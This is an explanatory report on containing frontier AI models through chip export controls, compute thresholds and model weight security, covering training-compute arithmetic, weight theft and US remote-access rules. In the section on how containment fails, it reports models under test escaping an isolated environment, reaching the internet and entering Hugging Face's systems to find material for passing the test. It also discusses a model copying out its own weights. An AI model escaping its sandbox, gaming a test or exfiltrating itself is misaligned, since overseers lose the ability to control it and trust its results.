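# International control of AI chips and the security of model weights under differing national laws

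## What containing an AI model requires

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models are very large files of numbers that run on specialised chips, which few companies can make. Containing a dangerous model means ensuring that nobody builds, copies or runs it, or another model with the same abilities, outside the oversight meant to govern it. This requires control of both the chips, which are needed to build or run such a model, and the file, because anyone with a copy and enough chips can run it.

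AI chips and model weights cross borders, but each state writes its own export and security laws and can fully enforce them only within its territory.

### Weights, training and inference

A model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network: layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, with connections running between them. Each connection has a strength, and the number that records it is a weight. The largest models have trillions. (Engineers also speak of parameters, which for this purpose means the same thing.)

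An algorithm sets the model's weights during training. The developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, the algorithm adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems. Using the finished model is called inference. When someone asks a question, the chips use the weights to compute an answer.

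Both activities use compute, which means computing work and, loosely, the chips that do it. Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. If current trends continue, Epoch expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

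### How much compute training takes

A rule of thumb gives the compute for a training run:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of a word. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, estimates in its study of how to protect model weights that there are about four tokens for every three words. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token used in training. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The chips then work backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, which takes about four more. *Do VSR Models Generalize Beyond LRS3?* (2023), a paper on lip-reading software, sets out the count this way, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) credits the convention to Kaplan and colleagues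 (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022).

Many large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters, meaning those that a token passes through, as in the estimates that *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, gives for a range of open models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and that it trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about 33 times as much, and would wrongly place the model above any legal threshold set at 10^26.

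The rule gives only the minimum compute a developer needs. It covers pre-training well, but post-training by trial and reward needs a different calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts about ten operations per parameter for each token the model writes for practice: two to write it, two to compare it with a reference copy of the model, and six to learn from it. The rule also omits the experiments and trial runs around the final training run. These and other research work use most of a developer's research compute, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

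### How large the file is

The size of the file follows from an even simpler rule:

file size = total parameters × bytes per parameter

Every parameter counts toward a model's size in bytes, active or not, because any part of the network may be needed for the next token. The size also depends on how precisely the developer stores each weight. An 8-bit number takes one byte, and a 4-bit number takes half a byte. DeepSeek publishes the unrefined base version of its 1.6-trillion-parameter model mostly in 8-bit numbers and the finished version mostly in 4-bit numbers, so the finished version's file is much smaller.

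Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, can be used to check the rule that a model's file size is its number of parameters times the bits stored for each. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters with 4-bit weights, so the file should be 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded 1.56 terabytes. The extra tenth or so probably comes from scaling factors the 4-bit format needs and from some parts of the network that are stored at higher precision.

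For example, a model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A link of 1 gigabit per second, which many offices and some homes have, can transfer the file in about 4.4 hours. To run the model, its weights must be loaded into the chips' memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes, so 15 chips would just hold the weights, and 16, which is two ordinary AI servers, would leave some 250 gigabytes for working data. At half a byte per parameter, the transfer takes 2.2 hours and eight chips are enough.

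Training the same model takes far more computation than running it. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, close to Kimi K3's 104 billion, and its developer trains it on DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H200 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usually used for training, and a well-run project might get 40 per cent of that. At that rate, the 16 chips that can run the model would need about a century to train it, while 10,000 chips would need two months.

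Training an AI model costs far more than running it. In 2024 figures cited by RAND, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a thousand tokens through a finished model cost less than half a cent. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The 16 chips are enough to hold the model, but running it efficiently for many users takes more. Moonshot AI (2026) recommends installations of 64 chips or more for Kimi K3, whose file is smaller than the one in the example.

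### Four ways containment fails

Another developer may train an equivalent model without obtaining the original model's files, and the original developer may have done nothing wrong. DeepSeek judged its V4 model to be about three to six months behind the best closed models on reasoning tests. Moonshot AI ranked Kimi K3 below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but ahead of the other models it tested. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, may have contributed a good deal to some of this progress.

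Someone may steal a model's weights. Producing them takes data, algorithms, engineers and a great many chips, but RAND points out that a thief needs only compute for inference and the architecture, meaning the plan of how the network fits together. The architecture is hard to keep secret, since many engineers know it and an expert might infer it from the weights. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions. Many safeguards are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that anyone who has the weights could remove these safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

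The developer may publish the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. This can be a considered and lawful choice that benefits researchers and users. But it permanently ends containment, because guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once anyone can download it.

Last, a model with enough skill at hacking could in principle send a copy of its own weights elsewhere. AI systems increasingly work as agents, which write code and operate computers with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. They were looking for material that would help them pass the test. To copy itself out, a model would also have to move terabytes unnoticed and find a dozen or more suitable chips at the other end.

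### Why chip controls and weight security need each other

Limits on chips most directly affect independent training, because it takes so many of them. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* reports that in July 2026 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Liang had reasons to blame his suppliers when talking to investors, but his remarks became public through a leak and are consistent with the large number of chips that training requires.

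Such limits slow a rival down but do not stop it, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the decline at a factor of about three each year, citing earlier work. If that rate holds, a model that takes 10,000 chips two months to train today will take about 370 chips the same time in three years. But Barnett adds that researchers need compute to develop and test more efficient methods, so a shortage of chips may also slow the decline. The dispute over how long chip limits can work is in large part about how much a shortage would slow it.

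Chip controls do far less against a stolen copy of a model. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in use at the end of 2025 had the computing power of around 12 million Nvidia H100s, assuming new chips take half a year to come into service. At least half of that capacity served users other than OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. A thief who needs 16 chips needs only about one in every 750,000. No export control is that precise, and a thief who cannot buy chips can rent them. A government also cannot simply allow chips for running models and forbid chips for training them. MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify an international agreement notes that most chips can do both.

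Chip limits can restrict how many copies of a model can run. Inference takes two operations per active parameter for each token and training takes six, so a model in service has used as much compute as its pre-training did only once it has processed three times its training tokens. In the worked example, that is about 100 trillion tokens. A criminal group planning a few attacks would never come near that number, but a company with many millions of users might pass it quickly.

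Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a scenario in which training compute levels off while models use a hundred times more compute on each answer. Ord argues that a thief who wanted to run the model at its owner's scale would then pay much more to run it than training would have cost, so the theft would be worth correspondingly less. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* reaches a similar but milder conclusion, that heavier inference reduces the number of copies anyone can run at once and somewhat reduces the value of securing weights.

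Ord's premise has not held so far. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year, so stealing each new model saves a thief more money than stealing the last. Ord's argument also concerns use at scale. The cost of running a million copies gives little protection if a single copy can do serious harm, such as finding a way into a power grid's control system.

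Chip limits make stolen models more valuable to a rival because they make it harder for the rival to train its own. The theft takes a few hours of network traffic and a couple of servers, so without weight security a chip limit would become irrelevant to anyone with good hackers. The usual measure of a developer's weight security is RAND's scale of security levels, which runs from protection against amateur attackers to protection against the most capable states.

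Weight security also depends on limits on chips. Perfect security would protect existing models but would not stop the next developer from building its own. If followers really are three to six months behind, someone else would have the same dangerous ability within that time, and would perhaps publish it. Limits on chips could lengthen that interval. Weight security can in turn make chips easier to monitor. MIRI suggests that monitoring every copy of a deployed model, which is otherwise hard, may be feasible if the weights stay secure in a small number of data centres. *AI Security Priorities* proposes that hardware which keeps custody of the weights could let states verify each other's promises about where a model runs.

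Containing a model depends on where its chips and weights are located. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. If he was right about Thailand, an American rule on who may own a chip was only as effective as the checks on who was renting it in a third country. A developer that serves customers from data centres in several countries may also keep a full copy of the weights in each, under that country's law and within reach of its security services. A thief would need access only to the least protected copy.

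## Why governments try to limit AI through computing power

Developers build a model from data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are information that can be copied as easily as model weights, so a state that wants to withhold them has to keep them secret. Compute comes from chips, which are physical goods that someone has to manufacture, ship, house and power, and states have controlled trade in goods for centuries. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) used this contrast to make the case for compute governance, meaning rules and technical measures that limit or monitor who has AI chips and what they do with them. Most later work on compute governance starts from that case.

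### Four properties of compute

In this account compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Computing power is detectable in that outsiders can notice a large training run. At the working speed assumed earlier for an H200, a two-month run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 48,000 chips. With servers and cooling, they would draw around 65 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt powers roughly a million American homes, so the run would use as much electricity as a small city.

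Compute is excludable, which means that someone can keep it from a particular user. A manufacturer can refuse to ship chips, and a cloud company can close an account, but nobody can withdraw a published algorithm. Licensing rules for chips depend on this property. Compute is also quantifiable, whereas good data and good ideas have no comparable unit. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate an upper limit on how much training the company did.

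The concentrated supply chain is a less reliable basis for control than the other three features, because today's industry could change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists only the other three as properties of compute and treats concentration as a temporary opportunity that is already shrinking.

Sastry and colleagues did not endorse every way governments had used these measures. They warned that denying chips to a country gives its own chipmakers a stronger incentive to produce substitutes and concentrates power in the states and companies that keep access.

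### From lithography machine to data centre

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Fabrication plants, or fabs, then etch and fill the patterns, layer by layer, over several months. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does this for Nvidia, AMD and Google, mostly in Taiwan, though it has also begun production in Arizona. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a small number of fabs produce virtually all high-end AI chips.

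The processor also needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with weights. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC also leads in packaging, and at times a shortage of packaging capacity, more than of fabrication capacity, has limited how many AI chips Nvidia could sell.

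The finished chips go into data centres. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites 2025 data from Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI.) Public cloud regions with GPUs are spread more evenly across thirty countries, with 49 in the United States and China and 52 elsewhere.

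No country controls the whole supply chain, so a decision by the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea can delay a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia. The chain also gives governments much better control over new chips than over old ones. Barnett judges that tracking production is considerably easier than finding chips that manufacturers have already sold. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that, according to Epoch AI, data centres held about 20 million AI chips in the summer of 2026 and were on course to hold about 200 million by the end of 2028. If that forecast is right, about nine in ten of the chips in use at the end of 2028 will have been made after the summer of 2026.

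### What a compute threshold does

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or limit applies. It is convenient because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its data, whereas nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, introduced a threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy. Companies had to tell the government about models trained with more than that. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, because small specialised models can also be dangerous. The order also covered any single data centre with fast internal links and a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at that limit has about 100,000 H200 chips and would take a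 month to perform 10^26 operations. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, no publicly known model had been trained with that many.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures adopted its computing threshold. The definitions below come from the European Commission's *Article 51*, the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York amended its law to have largely the same scope as California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

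| Rule | Training compute | Main consequences | Applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines on the AI Act (not binding) | 10^23 FLOP | Indicates that a model is general-purpose; its provider must document it and summarise its training content | Guidelines issued July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Above 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; provider must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents | Enforcement from August 2026 |
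| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Report on each new model; safety incidents reported within 15 days; published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Close to California's | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 operations | Incidents reported within 72 hours; yearly independent audit if revenue exceeds $500 million | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

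None of these rules forbids a training run. They decide who has to disclose, assess and take care. Their reach is wide, since by the reading in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* the three state laws cover any developer whose models people in those states can use. (China has drafted thresholds too, for the export of models.)

Small differences in how compute is counted can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. The EU counts cumulative training compute, and California and Illinois expressly include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (the trial-and-reward stage). A rule of thumb puts the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4 model at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent below the EU's threshold. Post-training that used a thirtieth as much compute would push the total above it.

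The regulator would have to take DeepSeek's word for that. Ansari points out that none of the jurisdictions in the study (the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom) has an independent technical way to check the compute figures developers report.

### How fast a threshold erodes

The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen sharply. Stanford's *AI Index*, quoted by Gomes, reports that the price fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024 for a system at the level of GPT-3.5. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Competition and cheaper hardware explain part of this decline, and the paper estimates that better algorithms alone reduce the price by a factor of about three each year.

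These prices are for running models, whereas a threshold is based on the number of operations used to train them. A price war between cloud companies or a cheaper chip therefore does not change whether a given model exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 49 per cent more AI chip performance each year, which makes a training run of 10^26 FLOP about 70 per cent cheaper after three years. More developers can then afford such a run, and the threshold will apply to all those who report honestly.

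A developer slips under the line when training to the same ability takes fewer operations. If the requirement falls by a factor r each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ r^t

Published estimates of r differ widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the older figure of about 3, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest estimate. The lowest estimate in the table below is 2.23, which Epoch AI derives from the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

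Suppose that an ability takes exactly 10^26 FLOP today, or 48,000 H200 chips for two months. After three years:

| Yearly factor r | Compute needed (FLOP) | H200 chips for a two-month run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.23 | 9.0 × 10^24 | 4,300 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,800 |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 50 |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1, in two weeks |

Under Epoch AI's best guess, the computing power needed for the ability falls below the EU's threshold after one year and ends up at a thousandth of California's. Even at the slowest rate in the table, it is below both thresholds by the third year.

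The last row is hard to believe, and there are good reasons to distrust all the estimates of this kind. Most come from picking a level of ability, finding the models that reached it with less and less compute, and fitting a line through them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits such a line wherever it has at least three models. MIRI's figure averages over many levels of ability, using subjective weights. Epoch AI mentions fits of this kind that gave 30,000-fold a year, and concedes that one of its own papers may have overstated the growth rate by as much as nine times. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark, which looks like a gain in efficiency but is only partly one.

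The gains from better algorithms may also grow with the amount of compute used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in small experiments of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If this trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from the LSTM to a modern Transformer would exceed 20,000-fold. That is a very long extrapolation, but if the pattern is real, a developer with 50 chips gains far less from the same ideas than one with 50,000, and the table overstates how far the requirement falls.

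Better data may have the opposite effect. Epoch AI suspects that it accounts for most of the measured progress, and cites DistilBERT as an example. This small language model learned from a larger one and kept 97 per cent of its abilities, using 3 per cent of the larger model's training compute. A follower with access to a stronger model can use this method to train models of any size. So r is probably higher for developers who are catching up than for the leader, and the followers are the ones who might stay under a compute threshold.

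### Compute spent after pre-training

For some years most of the visible progress happened outside pre-training. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for how well its models predict text after pre-training alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite being almost three years apart. Thezvi concludes that OpenAI's gains over that time came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Pre-training has since become important again, with a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

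This weakens the laws less than one might expect, because they count the computing power used for reinforcement learning, but it makes outside estimates less accurate. Anyone can apply the rule of thumb for pre-training to a published model size, but companies rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning followed.

None of the thresholds in the table counts the compute a model uses to answer questions, known as inference compute. This is a gap, because a model below the threshold can become more capable by working longer on each problem. Barnett thinks governments might therefore have to monitor inference as well, but adds that if a dangerous level of ability takes a great deal of inference compute, only large clusters can supply it, and a regime that monitors large clusters would already cover them.

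### Training spread over several sites

Chips in a training run normally work in step. Each processes its own share of the examples, and every few seconds or minutes they all pool their corrections to the weights before continuing. At one byte per correction, each exchange is as large as the weights file. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, an exchange takes hours over a 1-gigabit-per-second link and almost three minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Training across distant sites therefore requires methods that let each site work alone for many steps between exchanges. Researchers have developed several, with some loss of efficiency.

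Spreading a training run across many sites mainly makes it harder to detect. The total computation stays the same, and so does the legal duty. If the 48,000 chips in the earlier example were divided among 100 sites, each site would have 480 chips and draw less than a megawatt. The reporting rule for clusters in Executive Order 14110 applied to single data centres, so it would not have covered any of these sites.

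Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would help because each site usually has to hold a copy of the model it is training. Governments could also lower the cluster size at which monitoring starts, or ask internet providers to look for the characteristic traffic. Barnett admits that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic, and that monitoring smaller clusters is more intrusive. Distributed training weakens detection by satellite or electricity meter much more than it weakens control over chip sales, because someone still has to obtain 48,000 chips.

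### China's own chips

Sastry and colleagues noted that a Chinese company had made a fairly advanced 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones. Some observers blamed American export controls for hastening this development, and others replied that China had been working towards independence long before the controls. Without EUV machines, Chinese fabs have to expose the same layer several times on older equipment, which is slow and spoils more chips.

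DeepSeek's chief executive said he could get only 16,000 Huawei chips when he wanted 200,000, which suggests that output is still far short of demand. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a compilation of public reporting from October, describes China as catching up quickly in models and electricity but more slowly in leading-edge chips. It cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that puts US training compute at about 16 times China's. That advantage alone would give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but distillation from American models closes roughly half of that gap.

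The shortage makes it impossible to keep pace with the frontier, but not to reach a fixed level. If each of those 16,000 chips did the work of one H200, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months. American, Dutch and Taiwanese export laws do not cover chips made entirely in China, and as these chips grow in number, only the Chinese government will be able to count them.

### Whether thresholds can keep up

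Defenders of compute thresholds reply that legislators can always lower them, and that the largest training runs still reach new capabilities first. Both points are true, and the second is stronger.

The European Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by itself, and California's Department of Technology must advise every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to update the definition. But the pressure so far has been to raise thresholds. France and Germany have pushed for a higher EU figure to spare local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). By April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, although tens of models were about to exceed the threshold (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

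There is a respectable argument for raising the computing threshold. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips and could in principle perform 10^26 operations in about two days. Crowell & Moring cite projections of more than 200 models above 10^26 operations by 2030. A threshold meant to single out the most advanced developers has to rise as they use more computing power, and California's law, SB 53, provides for advice on how to adjust it. But a threshold meant to catch a particular dangerous ability has to fall, so a single number cannot serve both purposes. California's legislature recognised this difficulty in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

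Lowering the threshold also increases the number of models a regulator must supervise. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year (r = 10), a threshold that tracks that ability drops from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP in three years. The EU's guidelines start to call a model general-purpose at 10^23, so the regulator would be supervising nearly the whole industry. Barnett expects this approach to become infeasible at some point if progress continues, for example once a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

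The claim that the largest training runs reach new abilities first is mostly right, although GPT-5 shows that the ranking by compute and the ranking by ability can differ. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the claim some support. It describes a study in which the largest algorithmic advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, so the companies with the most chips should usually find them first. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a 10^26 threshold covers that model. It also covers later models of equal ability for one year if the compute needed for that ability falls tenfold a year (r = 10), or for about two years if it falls threefold a year (r = 3). That may be enough for a law meant to give the government notice.

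Measuring ability directly would avoid the erosion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers compare their models' prediction scores and use them in shared safety standards. But such scores leave out post-training, vary with how a developer splits text into tokens, and become available only once training is under way.

A year or two of notice helps containment only if someone acts on it. A government could use the time to secure the weights and prepare defences, but the compute requirement would keep falling. Barnett therefore combines a compute limit with restrictions on research that makes training more efficient, and thinks some restrictions of this kind would probably be needed to hold AI back for more than a few months.

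## Controlling who can buy or rent advanced chips

Compute thresholds apply to developers that already have chips. Export controls apply earlier, when someone tries to buy the chips, and since 19 November 2026 the United States has also applied its controls to renting. Several governments license exports of advanced chips, but the American rules matter most, because American companies design most AI chips and American law still applies when the chips move between foreign countries.

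### How a US licence applies abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations. These list goods, software and technology that need a licence for certain destinations, recipients or uses. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them. BIS rates the power of a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

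TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832 (989.5 × 16). It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

Most of these chips never enter the United States. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and another company may build them into servers there and ship the servers to Malaysia. The regulations still apply because the foreign direct product rule requires an American licence for a chip made abroad if certain American technology, software or equipment went into making it. Practically every advanced fab depends on some of these. A controlled chip also stays controlled after a foreign company builds it into a board or server, according to National Law Review (2026).

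The first controls, in October 2022, depended mainly on the chips' destination. A year later, BIS added a rule based on where the buyer was headquartered. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that anyone selling a controlled chip anywhere in the world now needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Selling H100s to a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore requires a licence, even if the chips will be used in Singapore. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the requirement still applied.

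BIS cannot search a data centre in Malaysia without Malaysian consent. Its main power over foreign companies is to cut off their supplies by putting them on the Entity List, after which sellers need a licence to supply them with goods subject to US export controls. This is a serious threat to a data centre that buys new chips every year or two, but much less of one to a company that already has all the chips it wants.

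### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to extend licensing to the whole world in January 2025, during its last days in office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for advanced chips sent to any country and sorted countries into tiers by how easily their buyers could get one. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the top tier as the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, which could receive chips without individual licences. The bottom tier consisted of China and the other arms-embargoed countries, whose applications BIS would normally refuse. BIS would normally approve applications for most countries in between until each country reached a cap.

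The rule had exceptions for small orders and for trusted cloud companies. A buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. A cloud company could get a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries if it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. The rule also required a licence for the weights of some advanced models.

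Chipmakers and several allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It had no replacement ready, and the formal repeal came eighteen months later. National Law Review (2025) observed at the time of the announcement that once the rule was repealed, no American export control would restrict renting out computing power abroad.

Meanwhile, the administration relaxed its policy on direct sales to China. BIS (2026) announced in January that it would consider applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then,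 and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

### The remote-access rule

The replacement is an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. "Interim final" means that it took effect on publication, 19 November 2026, while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. The rule is meant to stop companies from evading the limits on buying chips by renting them in third countries. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

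Its central provision is a new section of the regulations, 744.24. A seller needs a licence if all of the following are true:

1. The goods are advanced chips or servers under entries 3A090 or 4A090, or related software or technology. (High-bandwidth memory sold separately is not included.)
2. The goods are going to a data centre outside the United States.
3. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted place have, or will have, the use of over 12,000,000 aggregate TPP there or across linked data centres, whether they rent it themselves or someone else rents it for them.
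4. The seller knows this. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips. The restricted places are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of these, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose.

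If a Chinese company wants to rent Nvidia's newest chips in Europe, BIS reviews the data centre supplier's licence application case by case, and none of the usual licence exceptions applies. BIS is stricter about sales, starting from a presumption of denial if the same company wants to buy the chips.

Data centres count as linked if physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by putting 500 chips in each of four linked buildings.

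The restriction also covers intermediaries. Suppose a start-up in Singapore with no Chinese owners rents 2,000 chips to train a model for a company in Hangzhou. According to the rule's preamble, quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that counts as access "for" the Chinese company, and so does merely providing AI models to such a company. If BIS applies the part about providing models literally, the restriction could cover a foreign business that runs a chatbot on rented chips and has Chinese corporate customers.

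BIS expects a seller, before shipping, to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted place directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

The duty continues after delivery. A data centre in Jakarta might lawfully buy 3,000 chips to serve Indonesian banks and, two years later, rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba. BIS treats that change of use as a transfer within Indonesia and requires its permission, even though the chips have not moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this requirement applies to whoever has the equipment at the time, even if they took no part in the original sale.

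The rule does not cover computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses which products a shopping site displays, provided that the supplier reports it to BIS. It also does not cover computing done inside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a chip in an American data centre has not been exported, so the rule's wording does not stop a Chinese company from renting it.

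**Existing customers.** A data centre that already provides a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. The period ends on 17 February 2027, and a pending application is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume", although BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule does not specify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

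Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these five countries unusually high, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. This requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, but the seller must file monthly reports on these transactions, including the product, quantity and end user for each.

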